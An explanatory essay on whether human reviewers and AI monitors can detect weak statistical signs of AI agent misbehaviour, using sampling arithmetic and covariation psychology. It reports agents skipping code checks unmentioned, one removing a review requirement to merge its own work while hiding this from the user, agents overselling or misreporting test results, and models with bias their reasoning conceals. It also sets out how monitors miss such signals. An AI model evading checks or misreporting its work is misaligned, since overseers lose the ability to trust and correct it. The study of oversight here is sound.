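# Can human reviewers notice weak statistical signs of AI misbehaviour?

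## Transcripts, reviewers and what makes a signal weak

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, running commands and using software tools. The companies and institutes that oversee agents keep records of their work, and people read some of these records to find misbehaviour. Often the misbehaviour is obvious to anyone who reads the right record. In other cases it may be only a slight pattern across hundreds of records, none of which would look suspicious on its own.

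Many programmers set up automatic checks that run whenever someone saves a change to a project's code, and a short option on the save command switches those checks off. In one session from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the AI research lab Transluce, a user asked a coding agent to prepare a change for others to review. The agent used the option on its first attempt, before any check had failed, and never mentioned it. Transluce rated this as a minor lapse that looked more like habit than intent, and a busy reader could easily miss it. Now suppose someone gathered 1,000 sessions from projects with such checks (the numbers here are invented) and found that the agent skipped the checks in 12 of the 200 sessions where they were slow and 16 of the 800 where they were quick. The agent would be skipping slow checks three times as often as quick ones, which would suggest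 that it gives up safeguards when they slow it down, but a reviewer could not see this pattern in any single one of the 28 transcripts.

### Who reads transcripts, and what reaches them

A transcript is the record of one AI session. It contains the messages, the agent's tool calls and their results, and the model's written reasoning if the developer keeps it. A reviewer is a person who reads transcripts to find misbehaviour.

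Transcripts are long and there are many of them. The Science of Evaluation team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, collected 6,390 transcripts by having nine models attempt 71 cybersecurity puzzles ten times each. Many ran to more than 10,000 words. If that were the average, one person reading 250 words a minute would need over two years of full-time work to read them all. The team instead read a sample of failed attempts at ten of the puzzles, noted what stood out, and wrote programs to measure those features across the collection. It also had a language model label messages in a subset. If nobody noticed a feature in the sample, the team had to find it another way, such as from an odd spread of transcript lengths.

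GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies usually monitor the agents they use in their own research and engineering. A separate AI model reads the transcripts and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then examine what it flagged, judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. A language model used in this way, to label or score transcripts for a stated behaviour, is called an AI judge.

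OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, sets out a longer chain for the company's internal traffic:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that work on a model's internal numerical states instead of its text.
- Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, an AI judge in the sense just given.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.
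- Human response comes after all of these.

The stated aim is to let responders step in before an incident escalates. OpenAI also tests the chain itself using recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also treats monitoring during training and deployment as one of three ways to measure how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. The other two are fixed sets of tests, and audits by people who try to provoke bad behaviour.

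Filtering of this kind suits flagrant acts, because it brings a handful of serious cases to people who could never read everything. It is less obviously suited to the skipped checks. A judge that scores transcripts one at a time, and is strict enough to ignore minor lapses, would discard all 28 of them. A more lenient judge would pass them on, but mixed in with every other minor lapse and without the 972 sessions in which no check was skipped. Reviewers need those sessions too to see that slow checks make a difference.

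### How often severe misbehaviour turns up in real use

Measured rates from ordinary use are still scarce. One of the few sources is the Transluce study, which covers about 8,600 coding-agent transcripts. They come from the lab's own coding-agent traffic and from *SWE-chat*, a dataset of sessions that open-source developers had with coding agents. *SWE-chat* holds about 6,000 sessions and 355,000 tool calls, or around 60 calls per session.

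An AI judge looked for two behaviours, monitor evasion and overselling. An agent evaded monitoring if it weakened or bypassed a check on its own work without the user's permission. It oversold if it left the user with a better picture of the work than the evidence supported. The judge marked a case as severe if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live, or if the conduct was flagrant.

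| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | In-house sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Each SWE-chat figure is based on just under 5,000 sessions, and each figure for the lab's in-house traffic on about 3,650. Severe monitor evasion occurred in roughly 95 of the SWE-chat sessions and at most one of the in-house sessions.

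The SWE-chat rate is an average over very different users. One developer accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, while thirteen others had one each. Transluce suggests that this developer's sessions contained explicit rules about code review, so the agents had more rules to break; many other sessions required no review and so could not contain evasion. Without that developer, the rate would fall to near 1%, unless the same person also supplied a large part of the sessions. A reviewer who moves from one team's transcripts to another's therefore has little idea whether to expect one severe case in fifty or almost none.

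### Four ways for a signal to be weak

A weak signal is a pattern of misbehaviour that is rare, small in effect, loosely correlated with its circumstances, or spread over several transcripts. Each of these properties makes the pattern harder to notice for a different reason.

A behaviour's rarity is measured by its base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of transcripts in which it occurs. A rare case can be blatant. In one SWE-chat session, a project's main branch (the shared, official copy of its code) accepted changes only after a reviewer approved them. The agent removed that requirement, merged its own unreviewed work, restored the requirement and told the user only that it was merging. Anyone who opens this transcript can see what happened. But at a base rate of 1.9%, a reviewer who opens twenty sessions at random will probably find no severe case of evasion.

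A small difference in rates is a problem even when the behaviour is common. The judge found overselling in 39.6% of SWE-chat sessions with Sonnet 4.6 and in 34.5% of those with Opus 4.6, both models from Anthropic. In twenty sessions with each, that comes to about eight cases against seven, and few readers would sense a gap. Over a million sessions the same gap would mean some 50,000 additional misled users. (This particular gap may reflect the work and not the models, since people used the two for different tasks.)

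The skipped checks illustrate a loose correlation with a circumstance. The agent behaved properly in 188 of the 200 sessions with slow checks, and it skipped quick checks 16 times, so the speed of the checks only weakly predicts the behaviour. A reviewer comparing two named models already knows what to compare, but here somebody must first think of the speed of the checks, out of all the things that vary between sessions, such as the programming language, the length of the session or the wording of the request.

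Finally, the evidence may be spread across several transcripts, with too little in each. Suppose an agent marks a failing test as "skipped" in one session, with a note to come back to it. In a second session, the agent runs the remaining tests and reports that everything passes. In a third, it cites that report as grounds for releasing the software. Every step has an ordinary explanation. A reviewer who reads all three transcripts can see that the software went out to users with a known fault, but three reviewers who read one transcript each probably cannot.

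A weak signal is a different problem from a single transcript that is hard to judge. Transluce's instructions to its AI judge include a label, "tough call", for transcripts on which repeated judgements would split about evenly. In one such case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page sat behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The statement was close to true, because the agent had written the link into the code and the release had gone through. More transcripts would not settle that case, but a clearer rule or a look at the page might. Transluce also found omissions hard to catch within a single transcript, because showing that an agent never ran a required review means checking all of it. With a weak signal, a reviewer could correctly label every transcript they read and still miss the pattern, because they read too few or never compared the right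 groups.

### Misses, false alarms and the demand for evidence

Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology for decisions under uncertainty, separates two reasons why a reviewer might fail to flag a bad transcript, which are low sensitivity and a high criterion. The framework calls such a failure a miss, and calls flagging a good transcript a false alarm. It assumes that each transcript leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, that bad transcripts arouse more of it on average, and that the reviewer flags any transcript whose suspicion exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells bad transcripts from good ones, whatever the criterion.

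Take two reviewers who each read 100 bad and 100 good transcripts. The lenient reviewer flags 93 of the bad ones and 31 of the good ones. The strict reviewer flags 69 of the bad ones and 7 of the good ones. The strict reviewer misses 31 bad transcripts and the lenient one only 7, yet they are equally good at telling the two apart. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

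where the hit rate is the share of bad transcripts that the reviewer flags, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the lenient reviewer this gives 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, and for the strict one 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2. The criterion, c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], is −0.5 for the lenient reviewer and +0.5 for the strict one.

Low sensitivity and a strict criterion need different remedies. Low sensitivity calls for better evidence, training or tools. A strict criterion calls for a change in what the organisation rewards or in how much time reviewers have to follow up what they flag. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), and a count of misses alone is not enough to tell whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed.

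When bad transcripts are rare, false alarms can also outnumber catches, even under a strict criterion. If the same reviewers read 1,000 transcripts of which 20 are bad, about the rate of severe cases in SWE-chat, the lenient reviewer catches 19 and raises about 300 false alarms, while the strict one catches 14 and raises about 69. If the strict reviewer is an AI judge and a person reads only what it flags, that person sees about 83 transcripts, of which roughly one in six is bad. The other six bad transcripts are among the roughly 917 that nobody reads.

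AI judges also have a criterion, and sometimes it is written down. Transluce told its judge to mark a case as severe only on strong evidence in the transcript, and to answer "false" wherever the facts were unknown, because the team wanted above all to avoid false alarms among the severe cases. That is a reasonable choice for a published estimate, but it means the rates of just under 2% are more likely to be too low than too high.

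### The two-by-two table

Loose correlations and small differences in rates require a different piece of arithmetic. Covariation is the degree to which two features occur together more or less often than chance would have it. To measure it for features that are either present or absent, one sorts every transcript into one of four cells. For the skipped checks, the table looks like this:

| | Agent skipped the checks | Agent did not | Total |
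|---|---|---|---|
| Slow checks | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| Quick checks | 16 | 784 | 800 |

ΔP ("delta P") is the rate of the outcome when the feature is present minus its rate when the feature is absent. Here it is 12/200 − 16/800, or 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. ΔP ranges from −1 to +1, and zero means the feature makes no difference to the rate.

The calculation uses all four cells, including the 784 sessions in which the checks were quick and no checks were skipped. A reviewer who looked only at the 28 sessions with skipped checks would find 16 with quick checks and 12 with slow ones, which could wrongly suggest that slow checks, if anything, go with better conduct. Reviewers who record only what strikes them cannot fill in the table afterwards. The team at the UK AI Security Institute similarly concluded from its own manual review that a tighter protocol should record whether features were absent as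 well as present.

ΔP measures an association but does not show what caused it. In SWE-chat, the judge found monitor evasion in 16.0% of sessions with Opus 4.6 and 6.0% with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which gives a ΔP of 0.10 for the newer model. But the two models were used in different, non-random sets of sessions, with only 168 for Opus 4.5, and Transluce warns against using these figures to compare models.

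### The argument against unaided reading

These definitions make it possible to state precisely why reading transcripts might fail as a safeguard. The argument has four premises:

1. Some misbehaviour shows only as a weak signal.
2. People judge weak covariation poorly.
3. Review work does not teach them which cues matter. A cue is any observable feature that a reviewer might go by, and its validity is how strongly it predicts the thing the reviewer is judging.
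4. Rarity makes people miss even cases that they would otherwise recognise.

Unaided reading is not enough, but it can help. The UK team found several of its models' faults by reading a small sample, and only then measured them.

The argument depends heavily on the first premise, and the evidence for it is incomplete. OpenAI offers some support on its alignment blog. It argues that certain failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use, and that users then react in subtle ways, sometimes without realising that anything is wrong, which a reasoning model can detect. If so, the only sign in any one session could be something as slight as a user asking a question twice. The Transluce figures support the premise only in part. They show that severe misbehaviour is rare, but the study counted a case as severe only when the transcript alone could prove it. It therefore could not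 find misbehaviour that shows up only across sessions, and how much of that exists is unknown. If there is very little, better AI judges working on one transcript at a time would meet most of the need, and people's trouble with covariation would matter much less.

The other three premises rest mainly on psychological experiments in which people judged or searched for things other than AI transcripts. Applying those results to transcript review is an inference. It seems safest for rare targets, where the reviewer's task most resembles the laboratory task.

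The four premises do not show that aids such as automatic grouping, statistical tests and better displays can make up for the loss, though this claim often accompanies the argument. A chart built on an AI judge's labels reproduces that judge's misses, and a reviewer who misreads the chart may be no better off than one who read the transcripts.

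## How much evidence a set of transcripts holds

When a reviewer fails to notice a pattern, they may have missed evidence that was there, or the transcripts may not contain enough evidence for anyone to notice it. Training, statistical tools and better displays can help with the first problem, but only more transcripts, or transcripts of a different kind, can fix the second. To tell which problem a reviewer faces, it helps to work out how much evidence a perfect reader, who labels every transcript correctly and keeps an exact count, would need.

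In the invented sample of 1,000 sessions, the agent skipped 12 of 200 slow checks and 16 of 800 quick ones. If speed made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such samples. A reviewer who read all 1,000 sessions without noticing the gap would have missed evidence that was there. But a typical sample of 50 sessions, ten of them with slow checks, would contain only one or two skipped checks in all, and even a perfect reader could learn almost nothing about the effect of speed from them.

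In extreme cases, even a close reading of a single transcript cannot show whether an agent misbehaved. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tests AI monitors on records of agents that either leaked information or did not. In some cases one record provably cannot settle the matter, although comparing several replays of the same task can. With k replays and a value drawn each time from a pool of four, an ideal reader's average accuracy on leaky and clean records is ½[(1 − 4^(1−k)) + 1]. That is 50%, or chance, for one record and 87.5% for two. The monitors could answer that they were unable to verify a case, the only correct answer for undecidable ones, but did so only 12.6% of the time. Llama-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean traffic. A monitor's firm verdict is therefore not evidence that the transcript contained enough information to justify it.

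### Seeing at least one case

Suppose a behaviour has base rate p and a reviewer draws n transcripts at random. Each transcript is free of the behaviour with probability 1 − p, and all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of transcripts contain the misbehaviour, a sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). For a 95% chance, the reviewer needs about 300 transcripts (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99), or about 3,000 if the rate is one in a thousand. At 40 minutes per 10,000-word transcript, reading 300 takes five weeks of full-time work and reading 3,000 takes a year.

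These figures assume a random draw from the whole collection. In the SWE-chat data, one developer's sessions contained much of the severe monitor evasion, so a reviewer who read 300 sessions from another developer could easily have found none.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate when a reviewer has read n transcripts and found nothing. At 95% confidence, the limit is the p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean transcripts, a perfect reader can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, which still allows for nearly 10,000 cases in a million sessions.

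Medical researchers use the rule when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* notes that a count of zero does not show that a treatment is harmless, and that it matters how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. Transcript reviewers can miss things too. If they catch only 80% of the bad transcripts they read, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, so 300 transcripts with no flags rule out only rates above 1.25%.

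### Telling two rates apart

One case is enough to show that a behaviour occurs. Showing that it occurs more often with one model than another, or under one circumstance than another, takes far more transcripts. The number depends on the two rates and on how much risk of error the reviewer accepts. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none (a two-sided test), and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's power). Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give this approximation for the number needed in each group:

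n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p̄ is their average, and 1.96 and 0.842 are the values from the normal curve that match the 5% and the 80%. For rates of 2% and 1%, the steps are:

- 1.96 × √(2 × 0.015 × 0.985) = 0.337
- 0.842 × √(0.0196 + 0.0099) = 0.145
- n = (0.337 + 0.145)² / 0.01², or about 2,300

A perfect reader would need about 4,600 transcripts in total, or a year and a half of reading, to have a good chance of noticing that a behaviour is twice as common in one group as in the other. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so, as Hickey and colleagues point out, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of transcripts needed.

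A similar calculation applies to a correlation r between two features. Statisticians convert r into ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a sampling error close to 1/√(n − 3) whatever the true correlation. A correlation of 0.1 becomes 0.1003, and detecting it takes ((1.96 + 0.842)/0.1003)² + 3, or about 780, observations. In the invented sample, the correlation between slow checks and skipped checks is 0.097, so even a perfect reader would need most of the 1,000 sessions to detect it. This calculation doesn't account for how well people judge correlations by eye.

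### What reading errors do to a comparison

Real readers make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer, or an AI judge, catches 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If p is the true rate of bad transcripts, the share flagged is 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p). At a true rate of 2% this is 0.016 + 0.049, or 6.5%. At a true rate of 1% it is 0.008 + 0.0495, or 5.75%. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.75, and most flags in both are false alarms. Putting 6.5% and 5.75% into the formula gives 0.903 / 0.0075², or about 16,000 transcripts per group. Reading both groups would take one person more than ten years.

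False alarms account for most of the increase, as separating the two kinds of error shows:

| Reader | Share flagged at true rates of 2% and 1% | Transcripts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| Misses 20% of bad transcripts, no false alarms | 1.6% and 0.8% | 2,900 |
| No misses, flags 5% of good transcripts | 6.9% and 5.95% | 10,500 |
| Both kinds of error | 6.5% and 5.75% | 16,000 |

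When flags are only going to be counted, a lenient reviewer needs more transcripts than a strict one, even though leniency may seem safer. The two reviewers in the d′ example were equally sensitive, but the strict one would need about 30,000 transcripts per group to tell a 2% rate from a 1% rate, and the lenient one would need about 89,000. Leniency makes sense when someone will follow up every flag.

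Reading errors do less damage when the behaviour is common. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* examines a clinical trial with 2,512 patients in which software reads medical notes to identify patients who had discussed the goals of their care. With perfect reading, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points. With software that caught only 80% of the discussions and wrongly flagged 20% of the other records, the smallest detectable difference was under 10 points. About a third of the patients were expected to have such discussions, so false alarms did not outnumber the true cases as they do at a base rate of 1%.

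All these calculations assume that the reviewer errs equally often in both groups. Such errors usually make a difference look smaller than it is. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls this a particular concern where associations are weak. Errors that differ between groups can be worse, because they can create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose two models both misbehave in 1% of sessions, but one writes in a style that draws false alarms 6% of the time instead of 5%. The reviewer would flag 6.74% of that model's transcripts and 5.75% of the other's, a bigger gap than the same reviewer would see if one model really misbehaved twice as often. More transcripts would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Someone who has measured the error rates can correct the estimates,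 but can't recover the precision lost to the errors.

### A hiring model that favours one group

The first premise of the argument against unaided reading is that some misbehaviour shows only as a weak signal. This needs empirical evidence, since arithmetic cannot establish it. Biased hiring decisions are probably the best-documented example. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen real résumés for IT jobs. The versions of each résumé differed only in details, such as name and pronouns, that suggested a Black or White, male or female candidate. The prompts included instructions against discrimination, and with simple prompts the models showed little bias. When the prompts also included realistic detail, such as a description of the employer's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of applicants,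 interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.

Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a résumé under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker". Both answers noted long experience, a military background and poor formatting, but one judged Williams's skills transferable and the other said Baker's background "might not put him in the top tier". A reviewer who read only one of these transcripts would see a defensible decision and no sign of bias. Karvonen and Marks checked the model's reasoning for all 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either.

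The bias is visible only when someone compares pairs. The usual method, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the model's two answers differ. Suppose a model is given 1,600 pairs and answers differently within 320 of them, accepting only the female version in 185 and only the male version in 135. Without bias, the two counts should be about equal. Their difference divided by the square root of their sum is 50/√320, or 2.8 standard errors, which is good evidence of a bias of about 3 percentage points.

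Biases of this size seem to be common. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for biases in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. One language model proposed features that might sway a decision, another wrote pairs of applications that differed in one such feature, and a third checked whether the tested model had cited the feature as a reason. Across seven models, they found 52 biases that the models mostly left unstated, ranging from 1.5 to 6 points, with a median of 3.1. Few reviewers would think to check some of these features, such as the formality of a loan applicant's prose. The evidence for the smallest biases is weaker, since the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for only 35 of the 52.

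They calculate that, when testing a single feature chosen in advance, they need about 1,600 pairs to detect a bias of 3.1 points if the model changes its answer on a fifth of the pairs. They tested dozens of features on each model, so they had to use a stricter threshold to keep out chance findings. At a threshold of 0.1%, they can detect only biases of 4.6 points or more with the same 1,600 pairs.

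Pairing also greatly reduces the number of decisions needed. If a model accepts about 40% of applicants, finding a 3.1-point gap between two separate groups takes about 3,900 decisions in each group, even if the groups are equally qualified. A company's archive normally allows only a comparison of separate groups, because real applicants do not apply twice under different names, and those groups may well differ in qualifications. To get paired decisions, the company has to go beyond reading transcripts and run an experiment in which the model judges altered copies of the applications.

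The model's written reasoning can sometimes make up for the missing pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, against 6% for GPT-4.1. But reasoning is least informative where the influence is subtle. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, nudged seven models towards particular answers and had a monitor read their reasoning. When the prompt openly steered the model, even with an instruction to conceal it, the monitor detected 60–94% of the resulting shifts. When the nudge was only a feature of the task or its context, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four settings. Realistic additions to the developer's instructions lowered detection to as little as 5% without removing the influence. *Value Leakage* (2026)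 likewise finds that, in every model tested, the model's own values shape its answers without this showing in the reasoning.

### A watermark that only a count reveals

A text watermark is not misbehaviour, but it shows how strong a pattern can be while readers see nothing. The scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, devised works on tokens, the words and word fragments from which a model builds its text. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary pseudo-randomly into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. The test statistic is

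z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In 200 tokens of ordinary writing, with γ at one half, one expects 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. The watermarked texts contained 159.5 on average, which gives z = 59.5/7.07, or about 8.4. With the threshold at z = 4, or about 128 green tokens, the test would wrongly flag about three ordinary texts in 100,000, and it caught 98.4% of the watermarked ones. The misses were mostly texts in which each token largely dictated the next, such as memorised passages. Routine lines of code leave just as little room for a watermark.

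Users do not seem to notice such patterns. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of SynthID-Text on live traffic to Google's Gemini chatbot. Google DeepMind built this watermark on a different sampling method. Across about 20 million responses, with and without the watermark, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on any of five aspects of quality. Nobody asked these people to look for a watermark, so the results show only that it did not bother them. But its designers configured it to preserve the model's normal distribution of text, averaged over the random seeds, so a reader without the key should not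 be able to notice it in a single response.

Whether a text contains enough evidence can therefore depend on what the reader already knows. Someone with the key can tell from 200 tokens whether a text is watermarked. An auditor without the key can still query a model many times and look for words that become more or less likely as the preceding text changes. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, cautions that such a test cannot always distinguish a watermark from a natural preference for certain words. Reviewers looking for misbehaviour are usually in the same position as the auditor without the key. They have to guess what to count, and any pattern they find may have an innocent cause.

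### Where serious misbehaviour is obvious

Weak statistical signs matter less when the misbehaviour is a single act with large consequences, because such acts are usually blatant once somebody sees them. If an agent lifts a review requirement to merge its own work, a reviewer can see what is wrong without a comparison group. The reviewer only has to come across one such case. At a 1% rate, 300 transcripts will usually include one, and an AI judge that scores transcripts one at a time can do most of the searching. False alarms also do less harm, because a second look can settle each one.

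Even blatant misbehaviour can be too rare for people to find by reading. If one transcript in 100,000 contains a case, a perfect reader would need to read about 300,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one, which is a century of full-time work. The known serious cases are also a biased sample, because they are the ones somebody noticed.

The objection fails when the harm comes from many small effects adding up. A hiring model with a 3-percentage-point bias would change the outcome for some 30,000 people in a million applications, yet a reviewer could read any one of those decisions without finding fault with it. An agent that slightly overstates its work in many sessions could do similar damage to a company that relies on its reports. The hiring studies show that a model can break an explicit instruction in a way that people can detect only by comparing many decisions. They don't show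 whether agents would also deliberately keep each step innocuous to avoid notice.

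## Judging whether two things go together

According to the second premise of the argument against unaided reading, people judge weak covariation poorly. An invented example shows how weak the covariation in a set of transcripts can be. A reviewer has records of 400 sessions with a coding agent and wonders whether the agent behaves worse under time pressure:

| | Agent misbehaved | Agent did not | Total |
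|---|---|---|---|
| User mentions a deadline | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| No deadline | 6 | 294 | 300 |

The rates are 6% and 2%, so ΔP is 0.04. For a two-by-two table with cells A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row, the correlation is

φ = (AD − BC) / √[(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)]

In this example, the correlation is (1,764 − 564) / √(100 × 300 × 12 × 388), or about 0.10. The agent misbehaves three times as often when there is a deadline. But someone who reads only the twelve bad transcripts finds six with a deadline and six without, which looks like no pattern.

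Even the full table is weak evidence that deadlines make a difference. If they made none and the twelve bad sessions fell at random among the 400, six or more of the twelve would mention a deadline about 5% of the time (Fisher's exact test, one-sided, p = 0.052). A reviewer who had not predicted the direction beforehand should use the two-sided test, which gives p = 0.08. It would be unfair to blame a reader for missing this pattern in 400 transcripts. The premise depends on whether people would notice a correlation near 0.1 given enough cases.

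In most experiments on judging whether two things go together, participants have an easier task than a reviewer does. *Judgment of Covariation* (Mata, 2016) describes five steps that the psychologist Jennifer Crocker identified. A person has to decide what data to collect, sample cases, classify each one, remember how many there were of each kind, and combine the counts. Experimenters usually do the first two steps for their participants, and often the third, while a reviewer has to do all five.

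### How strong a correlation has to be

The best-known experiment on judging correlations by eye, reported in *Informal covariation assessment* (Jennings, Amabile and Ross, 1982), used material that nobody could have a theory about. In one condition, people briefly studied ten pairs of numbers, decided whether the relationship was positive or negative, and marked its strength on a 100-point scale from "no relationship" to "perfect relationship". The true correlations ranged from 0 to 1. *Prediction and judgment as indicators of sensitivity to covariation of continuous variables* (Well, Boyce and colleagues, 1988) summarises the results. Ratings varied widely from person to person. On average, people placed correlations as large as 0.4 in the lowest 10 to 15 points of the scale, and their ratings reached the midpoint only when the correlation was close to 0.85. People did no better with pictures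 of men and walking sticks of various heights.

The average ratings roughly followed the formula 100 × (1 − √(1 − r²)). At r = 0.1, the formula gives half a point out of 100.

It is debatable whether such low ratings are mistakes. *Induction*, a set of course notes (Davies, 2007), quotes the psychologist Jonathan Baron's view that they are not, because the correlation coefficient is only one of many measures of association and people have no particular reason to use it. The formula 1 − √(1 − r²) supports Baron, since it gives the proportion by which knowing one number reduces the typical error in predicting the other. At r = 0.4 the reduction is only 8%, so a low rating is a fair estimate of how much the relationship helps with any one prediction. Knowing about a deadline likewise helps little with any one session, because the best guess is that the agent behaved well whether or not the user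 mentioned one. But an organisation that runs a million sessions with deadlines would want to know about 40,000 extra cases of misbehaviour, and a reader who judges a feature by how well it predicts single cases will dismiss this sort of relationship.

Ratings could also be low because people use the scale cautiously, in which case they might still tell a weak correlation from a stronger one. Well and colleagues tested this with 40 students, who saw figures on commuting distance and work efficiency for 60 employees at each of three fictitious companies. The correlations were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Before giving a rating, the students could study all 60 pairs of numbers on one screen for as long as they liked. The half of the students who only observed gave average ratings of 30, 33 and 57, so they hardly distinguished a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.6. Of all 40 students, 15 failed at least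 once to rate a stronger correlation above a weaker one.

The other students had to predict the efficiency of 30 employees in each company from their commuting distance, and saw the right answer after every prediction. They did much better at this than at rating. For each extra unit of distance, they raised their predictions by 0.65 points when the ideal increase was 0.6, and by 0.81 when it was 0.9. People can evidently use a relationship that they cannot put a number on. At a correlation of 0.1, their average slope (the increase per unit of distance) was close to accurate at 0.07, but the margin of error was ±0.13, so they may have been ignoring distance altogether. This slope also depended on which company came first. Students who had begun with the strongest correlation carried on as if distance mattered (0.21), and students who had begun with the weakest did not (−0.07).

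Malmi (1986), in *Intuitive covariation estimation*, defends people's intuitions more directly. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross had written that estimating covariation accurately takes mental operations "simply beyond our intuitive, informal capacities". Malmi suspected that earlier participants had done badly because they tried to work out the answer by adding and dividing. To prevent this, Malmi showed 142 students 100 pairs of three-digit numbers at a rate of almost one pair a second, then asked them to predict the partners of ten new numbers. Different students saw different correlations:

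| Correlation in the pairs | Average slope of the students' predictions |
|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.51 |
| −0.01 | 0.55 |
| −0.43 | 0.23 |
| −0.61 | 0.18 |

The students overestimated the two strongest positive correlations, but not wildly. In further experiments with lines and words in place of numbers, their estimates usually had the right sign and roughly the right size. These results correct Nisbett and Ross, but the correction doesn't extend to correlations as weak as 0.1. Students who saw a correlation of 0.20 made much the same predictions as students who saw unrelated numbers, and both groups predicted as if the relationship were fairly strong. Seeing the same pairs a second time lowered the estimates when the correlation was about 0.4 and made no difference when it was zero. Malmi suggests that people, like statistical tests, may need more data to detect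 weaker correlations. If so, 100 pairs were too few to detect a correlation of 0.1, since even someone who read the data perfectly would need about 780.

### Whether small samples help

The psychologist Yaakov Kareev argued in 1995 and 2000 that people's limited memory helps them notice sooner that two things are related. Someone who can hold only about seven cases in mind at once is in effect drawing small samples, and correlations tend to be stronger in small samples than in the population. A correlation cannot exceed 1, which skews the distribution of sample values and puts more than half of them above the true value.

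The effect is too small to help with weak signals. In samples of seven, the median correlation is about 0.53 when the true correlation is 0.5, and about 0.11 when it is 0.1. At 0.1, the samples also vary so much that four in ten show a correlation with the wrong sign. A reader who notices more relationships this way will therefore also notice many that point in the wrong direction. Cahan and Mor argue in *The effect of working memory capacity limitations on the intuitive assessment* that if people mainly retain the first cases they see, as Kareev's theory assumes, limited memory will strengthen the apparent correlation for some people and weaken or reverse it for others.

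When misbehaviour is rare, a small sample may also contain none of it, leaving no correlation to notice. The agent misbehaves in 3% of the 400 sessions, so about four out of five random samples of seven sessions contain no misbehaviour (0.97⁷ ≈ 0.81).

### Which cases people count

Transcript reviewers mostly deal with features that are either present or absent, and here the classic experiment is Jan Smedslund's from 1963. Smedslund gave nurses 100 cards, each supposedly describing one patient, and asked whether there was a relationship between a symptom and a disease. As Davies reports, the cards contained these numbers:

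| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 37 | 17 |
| No symptom | 33 | 13 |

Patients with the symptom had the disease slightly less often than patients without it (69% against 72%), yet 85% of the nurses said the two were related. Across several such data sets, the best predictor of a nurse's answer was the share of cases with both the symptom and the disease.

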